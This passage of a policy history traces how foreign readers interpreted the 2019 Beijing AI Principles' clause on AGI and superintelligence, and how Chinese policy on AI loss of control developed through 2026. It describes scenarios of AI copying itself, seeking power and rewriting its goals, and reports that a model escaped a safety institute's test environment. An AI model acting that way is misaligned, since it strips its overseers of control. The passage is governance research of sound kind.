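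Lori Han, a British science and innovation officer in Beijing, saw the principles as an opening for cooperation. Han (2019), in *London Tech Week*, described them as closely aligned with those of the UK and the EU, and as a sign that China was keen to engage with other countries. Her network was looking for a problem that Britain and China shared and on which Britain could "help shape China's approach". Han did not mention AGI. She was looking for common ground and had little reason to dwell on a clause with no counterpart in the OECD principles, which Britain had adopted in May.

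That October, a German data-protection journal reprinted all fifteen principles, including the last, on general and superintelligent AI. It added one introductory sentence and no commentary, so the reprint doesn't show what German privacy lawyers thought of that clause or the others.

### Scholars and policy institutes

The likeness to Western codes also interested academics, and Knight's article had some influence on them too. Morley and colleagues cite it when they report a "remarkable similarity" between the Beijing text and the common framework of AI ethics, and they describe BAAI in nearly his words, though they made their own comparison.

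They cared about agreement for practical reasons. If institutions everywhere accept roughly the same principles, outsiders can use them as a benchmark for judging what developers build. Agreement also makes "ethics shopping" harder, their term for choosing among the available codes to justify what one already does. A clause found in the Beijing text and hardly anywhere else did not serve these purposes, and their comparison omits it.

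*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, a survey of several countries by Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues dated 28 June 2019, lists four features of the Beijing text: its approach to unemployment, its warning against a "malicious AI race", its call to adapt policy as the technology develops, and its concern with long-term risks. Under long-term risks it names augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, which makes it the fullest scholarly account of the clause from 2019. One co-author, Li Hui of the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science, was not a foreign observer and regularly helps to draft Chinese government plans.

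Daly and colleagues paraphrase the clause in stronger terms than the original. They write that the principles considered "continuously making preventive and forecasting policy" on these risks. The official English version only encourages research and recommends that strategic designs "be considered". A reader who knew the clause from this survey would think that the principles' endorsers had called for policy on superintelligence. The survey also covers only narrow AI, which left little room to discuss what the clause meant.

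Daly and colleagues found that none of the Chinese documents had legal force or clear consequences for policy, a weakness they also saw in guidelines from elsewhere. Thilo Hagendorff, one of Daly's co-authors, also wrote the comparison of 21 guidelines that reported no discussion of malevolent AGI in any of them, so his two works of 2019 give very different impressions of the Beijing text.

Gal made the largest claim for the document, writing in her essay for Nesta that its practical approach, its long-term outlook and the way it tied familiar principles to Chinese philosophy were "unique among other global principles". The claim about philosophy is easier to defend than the one about long-term outlook, because the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter had both dealt with the long term earlier and at greater length. Gal also described the last clause only as long-term planning for AI's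 "expected development trajectory", so her readers would not learn that it concerned AGI or superintelligence.

In *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations*, a discussion paper from the UN's technology office, Hogenhout (2021) collected principles from several documents, including the Beijing and Asilomar texts. He sorted them under six headings, from "do good" to "control the AI". Both texts address superintelligence, but his combined list has no entry for it.

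This was probably not an oversight, because Hogenhout discussed AGI elsewhere in the paper. He wrote that most researchers thought it was decades, if not centuries, away. People should take an interest in it, he wrote, but worrying about specifics might not help when so much would change in the meantime, and the best they could do for now was build good ethical frameworks. Research leaders in Beijing also thought AGI was distant, but the drafters there concluded that research on its risks should begin early and continue. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone can learn something useful about a technology long before it exists. Hogenhout had a fair point in 2021, since researchers could not examine a system that nobody had built. But some questions, such as how to specify a goal so that a machine does what its designers meant, do not depend on knowing exactly what the machine will look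 like.

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, Arcesati's June 2021 study for MERICS, was the most thorough foreign study of Chinese AI ethics. It found a large gap between broad principles and the standards, laws and company rules that would put them into practice. Other countries have this gap too, but MERICS considered it especially wide in China, where the Communist Party regards AI as a core means of governing and ranks political security above individual rights. MERICS also took the ethical debate seriously, finding scholars who sincerely wanted to make AI beneficial, companies that did real research on privacy, and a government that listened to both within limits it had set.

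MERICS's account of the Beijing principles focused on their practical goals and on harmony between people and machines. It used the phrase "long-term challenges" to mean the unemployment and changes in social ethics that concerned the leadership, not AGI. Searching Chinese documents for "long-term" risks can therefore mislead, because the phrase often refers to social effects unrelated to superintelligence.

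MERICS and Gal both reported that BAAI consulted universities and companies before it released the text. Neither described a meeting or a change that resulted from one, and MERICS describes the principles in wording close to Gal's. Both accounts support the general claim that the drafters consulted others, but add little to the limited record of how the text came about.

### Readers concerned with AI safety

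Readers who already worried about advanced AI noticed the clause sooner. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the principles in his newsletter Import AI on 3 June 2019. *China's AI principles call for international collaboration* (Clark, 2019) has "AGI" in the line beneath its headline and quotes the sentence about research on potential risks. Clark chose that sentence as one of three highlights, along with the principles on data monopolies and on training.

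But he was mainly struck, as the headline suggests, that a Chinese text stressed international cooperation at a time of rising tension over AI. He also noted that the American government had not yet set out its own principles, although it had supported the OECD's. He did not ask whether the AGI clause would lead to any research. He told readers to regard the principles as a "prism" through which the Chinese government would seek to regulate AI, which overstated the authority of a research institute's initiative.

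The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend, also listed the story in its 57th issue, under the Xinhua headline "Beijing publishes AI ethical standards". A reader commented that "Beijing" here meant a group of institutes and companies that happened to be mostly in the city, rather than the national government. This was a useful correction for anyone who read only the headline, but it went slightly too far. The science ministry and the city government supported BAAI, and a publicly funded institute's document differs somewhat from a private group's.

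In an online discussion about existential risk, one participant did not know of a single major group in China that professed to care about existential risk from AI, and asked for examples. Another replied by quoting two of the Beijing principles in full, the one against a malicious race and the one on long-term planning. This second participant had come across the document by chance when it came out, and suspected that many people in relevant positions in China might take the matter seriously without foreigners knowing.

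The reply was a fair but partial answer to the challenge. The two principles prove that a prominent Chinese institute had publicly raised AI races and the risks of superintelligence. But they do not mention extinction or permanent catastrophe, or show how many of the endorsers had thought about either.

Specialists on China generally attributed the document more accurately. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI, covered the principles in its 52nd issue and later called them BAAI's. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) reported that about 1,500 people attended the institute's autumn conference, including more than a hundred leading experts from China and six other countries. Some foreign researchers could therefore have asked the drafters in person what they meant by "strategic designs".

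By 2026, people looking for evidence of Chinese concern had stronger material than the principles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, compiled a memo of Chinese statements in favour of international coordination on AI. The July 2026 version of the memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), mentions Zeng in four entries but never cites the Beijing AI Principles.

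The Zeng statements that MIRI chose help to explain the omission, because they are much stronger than a clause that encourages research on "potential risks". In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and that people had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. He signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest systems, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. In an interview in March 2024 he said a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

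MIRI also states that China has signalled its willingness to engage since at least 2017, citing that year's national plan in a footnote, but every statement the memo quotes dates from 2023 or later. The Beijing principles would have partly filled that gap, and their clause on global cooperation fits the memo's theme. MIRI may have left them out because it was collecting statements by officials and prominent individuals, or may not have had them in mind. A reader of the memo would not learn that Zeng had put superintelligence into a public document four years before he spoke at the Security Council.

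### The surveillance objection and the replies to it

The most common criticism abroad was that a country using AI for mass surveillance had no right to publish principles on privacy and dignity. TechNode made this argument in the most detail. It accepted that the drafters had probably written in good faith, but found their text hard to take seriously given the government's actions. It cited the state's Skynet and Sharp Eyes public monitoring programmes, mass surveillance systems in regions with large ethnic minorities, and an August 2018 paper on models that could identify a person's ethnicity. The National Natural Science Foundation, a state agency, had funded some of the paper's authors.

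The ethnicity models were the most damaging example, because sorting people by ethnic group is hard to reconcile with a principle that developers should reduce discrimination. Cameras in a railway station are much easier to defend, since they arguably protect everyone, including the people they film. MERICS was still reporting ethnic profiling two years later, and cited the treatment of Uighurs in Xinjiang.

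Alibaba and Baidu both belonged to the alliance that endorsed the principles. According to TechNode, Alibaba brought its system for managing cities to Shanghai in May 2019, the month the principles were released, with 1,100 face-recognition cameras. Baidu was helping to build Xiong'an, a new high-tech city near the capital. MERICS noted that the government is often a major customer of such firms, so a company that took its ethical promises literally might lose some of its best contracts. Internal safeguards at facial recognition firms were also of uncertain value. Megvii, one of BAAI's corporate backers, set up an ethics committee, but one of the committee's listed international members told MERICS that he had never joined.

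Gal's essay reported that Chinese authorities were strict about personal data, reviewed public services periodically, responded to complaints about leaks, and suspended or banned services that broke the rules. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that China has no privacy protection, but it does not address TechNode's complaint, which was mainly about the state. MERICS found that the data rules placed wide restrictions on companies but left the government almost free to collect and use personal data for public security and policing.

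Many Chinese people also worry about their privacy. MERICS reported a 2019 survey in which more than 70 per cent of respondents feared privacy violations from facial recognition. The Hannover Messe item claimed that most citizens accepted the interference with privacy that social credit required. Both findings could be true, since they concern different systems, but the survey makes it unlikely that the drafters were writing about privacy only for foreigners. When Baidu's head, Robin Li, said in 2018 that Chinese people were willing to trade privacy for convenience, he drew intense opposition on social media. In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its face-recognition gates, and won.

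Zeng himself criticised some uses of the technology. In his November 2020 slides for a forum of Europe's national ethics councils, Zeng (2020) imagined a pupil whom cameras had watched throughout childhood, analysing every emotion. Such a pupil might refuse to study AI, or might take "revenge" by inventing something to protect people from AI surveillance. He also noted that cameras in schools might help to prevent bullying. One would expect this from somebody who took the privacy principle seriously. But criticising cameras in classrooms is much less risky for a Chinese academic than criticising the police, and we can learn little from it about what he thought of Xinjiang.

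MERICS offered an explanation of how the leadership could endorse both ethical principles and surveillance. In the Party's view, national security and stability are the highest collective goods and come before privacy and individual rights. Using AI against people the Party regards as a threat is then consistent with ensuring that AI does not harm the majority. The Beijing text is compatible with this view because it does not rank its principles, so the Party can rank them itself. This explanation weakens the charge of hypocrisy, but it also makes the principles less reassuring, because an official could follow them sincerely without changing any practice.

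Defenders of the Beijing principles can point out that Western codes also lacked force. Daly and colleagues quoted the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group and then accused it of "ethics washing" for removing its "red lines" from the final guidelines. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world, ahead of American and Chinese efforts. In June 2019 the same group recommended that governments ban mass scoring of individuals and commit to not carrying out mass surveillance. These recommendations had no legal force either, but they named the practices and the governments responsible. The Beijing text does neither, and it is hard to imagine an institute that depends on a ministry and a city government publishing such recommendations.

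TechNode answered its own objection pragmatically. It argued that no norm on AI would be effective without China's agreement, just as with carbon emissions, so the rest of the world should welcome a Chinese contribution whatever it thought of Chinese domestic policy. MERICS came to much the same conclusion for Europe. It advised Europeans to engage with Chinese partners, treat official talk of ethics with great caution, and push back against surveillance technology and its export. This seems right, since one can negotiate with a government without trusting its statements if one can check what it does.

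The objection about surveillance is weaker against the AGI clause than against the principles on privacy. A government that wants control over its citizens also has reason to fear a machine that nobody can control, so surveillance is no evidence that Chinese worries about superintelligence are insincere. The objection does affect the clause's second sentence, which says AI should always be beneficial to society. MERICS noted that the Party claims to be the only legitimate representative of collective interests. By that view, a very powerful system that obeyed the state and oppressed a minority might still count as beneficial. TechNode discussed both the clause and surveillance but did not connect them.

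### Errors that recur

The most serious mistake concerns who issued the text. English-language newspapers use "Beijing" to mean the Chinese government, so the Xinhua headline and the title of the principles were easy to misread. Clark wrote in his headline that "China" had published the principles, and CMS asked why "Beijing" suddenly cared about ethics. Knight correctly described BAAI as an organisation backed by the ministry and the city. The Hannover Messe item, which credits Technology Review, changed this to a claim that the ministry and the city had commissioned the code. Gal listed the principles among "government-endorsed" documents, which is nearer the truth but still more than the evidence supports.

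Some writers also gave Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent a larger role than Xinhua had. Clark and CMS kept Xinhua's distinction between the firms and their league, but Daly and colleagues, TechNode and Digital Watch treated the firms as supporters in their own right. According to Knight, the three firms collaborated on the text; according to Han, BAAI consulted them; and according to the Hannover Messe item, they helped draft it. Clark also repeated Xinhua's mistake about Zeng's post at BAAI.

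New America's introduction to the national principles also gave the wrong release date, 28 May, though the error does little harm. CMS and Han gave 25 May, and Morley and colleagues placed the release three days after the OECD's, which is also 25 May.

*The Beijing AI Principles*, an entry in You On AI's online guide, confuses the fifteen Beijing principles with the eight national ones of June 2019. It gives the correct date, institute and drafter, but lists the eight national principles as the contents. It also argues that the order of the principles matters and that the text made harmony its first value. In the real document, the first principle is "Do Good", and harmony appears in the title of the twelfth. Anyone who relied on the entry would also miss the AGI clause, because the titles of the eight national principles do not refer to AGI.

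These mistakes can reinforce one another. Clark sees the text as a guide to government regulation, Daly and colleagues paraphrase it as calling for continuous policy on superintelligence, and Knight describes the companies' role. A reader who combined these accounts would conclude that in 2019 the Chinese government, together with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, adopted a policy on the risks of superintelligence. The official *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* support only the much weaker claim that a research institute and its endorsers encouraged research on the subject.

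| Reader | What the reader took from the text | Mention of the AGI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, in Finadium's reprint (2019) | Likeness to Western codes, contrast with surveillance | None in the reprinted passages |
| Clark (2019) | Call for international cooperation, guide to future regulation | Quoted |
| CMS (2019) | Willingness to discuss privacy | None |
| TechNode (2019) | More substance than the OECD text, little credibility because of surveillance | Half a sentence |
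| Daly and colleagues (2019) | Jobs, AI races, adaptable policy, no enforcement | Paraphrased too strongly |
| Han (2019) | Alignment with British and EU principles | None |
| Morley and colleagues (2019) | Evidence of a shared ethical framework | None |
| Gal (Nesta) | Practical, long-term, rooted in Chinese philosophy | As "long-term planning", without naming AGI |
| Hannover Messe (undated) | Vague rules, compatible with social credit | None |
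| Hogenhout (2021) | One source among several for a merged list | None |
| MERICS (2021) | Practical goals and harmony, wide gap between principle and practice | None in its account of the text |
| You On AI (undated) | Harmony as the first value, from the wrong list | None |
| MIRI (2026) | Nothing: it quotes Zeng's later warnings instead | None |

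## The long-term concern in Chinese policy, June 2019 to December 2026

The concern behind the last Beijing principle appeared in a national document just over three weeks later. On 17 June 2019 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, whose members included Yi Zeng, issued its eight Governance Principles, the last of which ends with a sentence on the risks of more advanced AI. Chinese officials returned to the subject many times over the next seven years, but they seldom referred to AGI or superintelligence and increasingly described the danger as a loss of human control.

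### The last sentence of the national principles

The table sets the two passages side by side in their published English versions.

| | Beijing AI Principles, 25 May 2019 | Governance Principles, 17 June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | A principle of its own, "Long-term Planning" | Last sentence of the principle "Agile Governance" |
| Subject | "potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | "potential risks of higher level of AI in the future" |
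| Activity | Continuous research and "strategic designs" | Continuous "research and foresight" |
| Verbs | "should be encouraged", "should be considered" | "are required" |
| Aim | AI that "will always be beneficial to society and nature" | AI that "will always be beneficial for human society" |

Both passages call for continuous research, then mention "potential risks", then express the hope that AI "will always be beneficial". This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Zeng, who worked on both texts, is the obvious link. The committee didn't necessarily copy the Beijing clause, because the two texts were being drafted at the same time and the sentence could have been taken from either one. Zeng's 2018 paper makes him the most likely source of both. It is unknown who proposed the sentence to the committee. The wording may also match more closely in English than in Chinese, if the same people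 translated both texts.

The phrase "higher level of AI" is much less demanding than the Beijing wording. AGI and superintelligence refer, however vaguely, to a particular kind of system. Next year's face recognition software may be at a higher level than this year's, so an official who commissioned a study of it could claim to have followed the national sentence. The vaguer phrase had an advantage for a ministry whose own vice minister considered strong AI remote, because it committed nobody to the view that AGI was possible.

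The sentence also leaves out nature, although the national principles call for green development elsewhere. The committee added "foresight" and placed the sentence in a principle about detecting problems early and adapting the rules to the technology. Officials could therefore use the research when they revised the rules, a purpose the Beijing clause did not give it. The English verb is also stronger, "required" instead of "encouraged", but it had no more legal force because the committee created no supervisor and no penalty.

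The committee's 2019 principles included only one sentence on future risks, which did not specify any danger, and dealt with control separately. Under the fifth principle, AI systems should become steadily more controllable, and the means of assessing and controlling them should improve. This principle applied to existing systems and did not mention the future.

### The principles for children

The most direct application of the Beijing text was the set of principles on AI for children that Zeng was presenting by November 2020. They repeat the four technical qualities from the 2019 principle on controlling risks and add that products for children must meet "higher standards". They also fill a gap in the 2019 principle on informed consent, adding that children and their guardians should have the right to refuse, to erase data and to revoke permission.

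The endorsers overlap heavily with those of 2019. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance lists BAAI, the industry alliance, the Academy's institutes of automation and computing technology, and institutes within Peking and Tsinghua universities. Unlike the 2019 note, it also names individual companies, including Xiaomi, Megvii and the tutoring firm TAL. The children's principles contain nothing on AGI. Their references to the long term concern effects on a child's growth over several years, for instance when a product brings quick gains and does harm later. Zeng's work on present uses and his work on superintelligence had begun to appear in separate documents.

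### Human control in the Ethical Norms of 2021

In September 2021 the ministry's committee issued its Ethical Norms for a New Generation of AI. One of the six basic norms asks people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), an analysis for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, treats this as the first hint that worries about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) were entering Chinese policy.

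That claim needs some adjustment, because the same committee had asked for research on the risks of future AI two years earlier. Sheehan begins his account of Chinese concern around 2020 and mentions neither set of principles from 2019. Still, he has a good reason for singling out the 2021 phrase. Chinese leaders had spoken for years of AI that was safe or secure, reliable and controllable, and the context suggested that they meant national security and the state's hold over the technology. These formulas are hard to interpret because 安全 (anquan) means both safety and security. "Human control" describes the relation between people and a machine, so it is much harder to read as a call for domestically made chips.

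The 2021 norm on human control applies to every AI system, including a factory robot with an emergency stop. The committee wrote about the future in 2019 and about human control in 2021, and only the two documents together suggest anything like the worry about a superintelligence that nobody can stop. The Norms are stronger evidence than the 2019 sentence that the committee had thought about what could go wrong, but weaker evidence that it had AGI in mind.

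A clearer statement appeared the same year in an academic paper, evidently the one on countermeasures to AGI risk that Huang Tiejun of BAAI also co-wrote. As Sheehan describes it, Gao Wen and his co-authors explained how an AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human abilities, and wrote that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao, who runs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen, was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders.

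Neither the paper nor the Norms had much immediate effect on regulation. Sheehan calls the Norms soft law from a single ministry. The binding rules that followed, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required safety evaluations, but mainly to stop politically sensitive content or protect citizens' economic and social rights.

### From the Security Council to the safety frameworks

At the UN Security Council briefing in July 2023 where Zeng warned about superintelligence, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, raised the loss of control over AI. He wanted to prevent AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and to ensure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments", as quoted by MIRI. A government can endorse the ambassador's request for a way to stop AI more easily than Zeng's speculation about a machine's motives.

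In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". Sheehan thinks this repeats the 2021 Norms and concludes that the top leadership had now endorsed their principle. The similar wording supports him, but it is the only evidence. Chinese agencies commonly repeat approved phrases, and a speechwriter could have found this one in many places by 2023. From then on, whatever the phrase's source, officials could write about human control without going beyond what Xi had said.

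A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to Reuters reporting in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, it was the first Chinese framework to explicitly describe a future loss of control. Unlike the Beijing clause, it gave a specific scenario. The framework could not rule out that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

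A second edition of the framework followed in September 2025. In its revised scenario, AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it begins to gather resources, copy itself and seek power. The edition also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on the regulator's website describes this principle as a guard against risks to human survival and development, and mentions AI "breaking loose". This language is much more specific than the "potential risks" of 2019, because it names the behaviour to look for and the stakes. It also comes from an agency that writes binding rules, though the framework itself is guidance.

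It is doubtful that the Beijing principles contributed to the scenario. The cyberspace regulator is a different body from the science ministry, and the framework and the 2019 text have no author in common. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises Chinese experts' commentaries on the framework's first edition. Experts from one state laboratory called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and a statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice. The international debate after 2022 is a more likely source for the scenario than the 2019 clause, which did not contain one.

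The standards committee has also tried to turn the framework into technical standards. Its draft plan of January 2025 covers 24 current and future standards, including a proposed guide to safety guardrails against loss of control. Concordia could not tell whether anyone was writing the guide. By May 2026 three government agencies had issued a policy on AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must be able to discover, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

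Operational loss of control, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, is a smaller matter than a machine that competes with humanity for power, but the two problems may be related. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the closed test environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was examining it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape such environments and attack real systems. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a shorter version of the Reuters story, adds that Chinese standards provide for outside bodies to test and audit open models, so some checking need not depend on the developer's own claims.

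### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi himself spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. MIRI quotes him as saying that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

Rebecca Arcesati, who wrote the 2021 MERICS study of Chinese AI ethics, examined the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments by specialists. She believes it contains Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, though he had raised the danger in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. She could not tell whether the leadership worries about alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what people intend. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is one sign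 that it might, since an inherent risk would presumably come from the design of the model itself. But the Party's main theory journal had published an essay the day before that gave human control a much wider meaning, which included preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that Xi gave AI safety a prominent place in the speech, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or deal with it in one dutiful phrase. She attributed the change to two things. Chinese models had nearly caught up with the best in the world, so their dangers no longer seemed distant, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to address what other countries fear. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. These motives could all operate together, and we can't tell them apart from the speech alone.

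Xi also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", a question close to the one Zeng had been asking since 2018. In August 2025 the State Council published a plan for spreading AI through the economy, with a passage on "human–machine symbiosis" in social governance, as the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) translates it. The Beijing text also uses the word, in its phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis". But the two uses have only the word in common, since the State Council was writing about software agents in public administration and Zeng was writing about a partnership between forms of life.

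### Zeng and the institutions of 2019

After 2019, Zeng worked with people who shaped international discussion of AI risk. He served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI and on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence commissioned by the British government and led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In China, he kept his seat on the national governance committee and became director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), another Carnegie study, is the source for these details.

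The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of an international AI summit in Paris. MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, when the Carnegie study of the association came out. Zeng was involved early. In September 2024 he showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the association's Chinese name.

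Eight institutions founded the association, and four of them had released or endorsed the Beijing AI Principles:

- BAAI
- Peking University
- Tsinghua University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences

The other founders are two Shanghai laboratories and two think tanks under the industry ministry. The overlap proves less than it seems to, because any list of China's leading AI research bodies would include the four that overlap, whatever they had signed in 2019. The association is also centred on Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number. Its best-known figures work there, including Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 Norms, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

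Singer and colleagues trace the association mainly to events abroad. In November 2023, Britain held a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park, which China attended and where Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes. Chinese experts then wanted one too. In June 2024, several of them welcomed the idea during a panel with the American physicist Max Tegmark at BAAI's annual conference. Singer and colleagues begin the Chinese side with a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. That description fits Zeng, but they don't mention the Beijing principles.

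The association's launch document is much more direct than the 2019 clause. It refers to AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" and encourages countries to invest more in safety research, a step the Beijing AI Principles do not mention. Both the English and Chinese versions call for scientific agreement on red lines. The English version also says the international community should "set early warning thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese asks only for early warning about them (进行预警), with no word for thresholds. The Chinese proposal is weaker because a threshold is a fixed point at which somebody must act.

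In practice CnAISDA can do little. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget, and only an English-language website, while Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and over a hundred staff. They also could not establish its exact relationship to the government. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of its English name. They conclude that the government probably backed it mostly to take part in global discussions, though they think the experts themselves are sincere. CnAISDA's members do some of the testing that the association does not. BAAI, for example, has evaluated models for safety and worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

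Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which reporters in 2019 wrongly described as signatories of the Beijing principles, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Between them, Singer and colleagues and Concordia name all three among the seventeen Chinese companies that did so. AIIA, a different industry alliance from the one behind the Beijing principles, sponsored the commitments. The companies agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, test their systems rigorously, allow some outside oversight and advance research on frontier safety. The commitments are voluntary, but a state think tank asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, though nobody seems to have asked the 2019 endorsers for anything similar.

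### AGI as a goal and the refusal to slow down

Several institutions that endorsed research on the risks of AGI were also helping to build it. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Its head is Song-Chun Zhu, who had spoken on the road to general AI at BAAI's conference in 2019. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including brain-inspired systems, Zeng's field.

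The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, uses this history to argue that AGI has become an explicit goal of national policy. The evidence for this is good for the city but thinner for the central government. Much of the national material concerns large models and their use in industry, which the foundation's own article sometimes calls "AGI-adjacent". The Chinese phrase for general AI also appears in the name of a competition in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 enterprises, most of which were presumably applying general-purpose models to their business and had no plan to build a machine with human abilities. Some firms do use the phrase literally. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

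Chinese leaders have tended to present safety as a condition of developing AI quickly. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver without working brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence. He also warned against reckless competition between countries, much as the Beijing AI Principles had warned against a "malicious" race.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow frontier AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. According to CNA, China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, Global Times, a Party newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". Tse, whose 2019 slides had collected Chinese warnings about AGI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely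 agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

The suspicion had some basis, since a slowdown led by American companies would have suited companies that were ahead. But it let the newspapers avoid the question of whether the pace was dangerous. Chinese regulators have sometimes delayed AI themselves. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months until the rules on generative AI were ready, but this delayed only product releases and did not stop anyone from training more capable models.

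Gao Wen gave the fullest version of the official-sounding case at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026. "Development is paramount," he said, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He did not want regulators to curb progress over any single worry, but said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

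His exception fits the 2021 paper better than the headline suggests, because a machine that rewrites its own goals is close to the kind the paper warned about. It also goes further than the fifteenth Beijing principle, which set no conditions on building anything. But Xue Lan, who moderated the session, pointed out that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If so, a rule that applies only to models that rewrite their goals might not take effect until the damage is done. Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked AI strategy institute, compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation go together, and wanted the law to require companies to report incidents.

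Zeng took a different position in 2026, having told China Daily that safety should come before speed. The lead drafter of the Beijing clause and one of the government's senior advisers on AI both took the risks of AGI seriously but disagreed about what to do.

### "Super intelligence" in the talks with Washington

In September 2026 the word "superintelligence" entered relations between China and the United States as another name for AI. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese State Council's statement the next day is worded almost identically but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article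 on the ChinaTechNews site, includes both texts and credits Trump with coining the term "super intelligence", although BAAI had used "superintelligence" in its ordinary sense seven years earlier.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. Chinese officials did not use it in their English statement, perhaps to avoid an American slogan or to keep a word that already had a technical meaning. The title could easily mislead anyone tracing the idea of the fifteenth principle into thinking that the two governments had opened talks on machines far beyond human ability, when the dialogue covers AI in general.

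The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his hope that the two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The second aim is very close to the Chinese formula. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for more communication on safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Global Times account, like the September statement, uses the term "artificial intelligence".

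The most specific result so far concerns weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. It covers what commanders delegate to AI and does not address systems that escape their operators' control.

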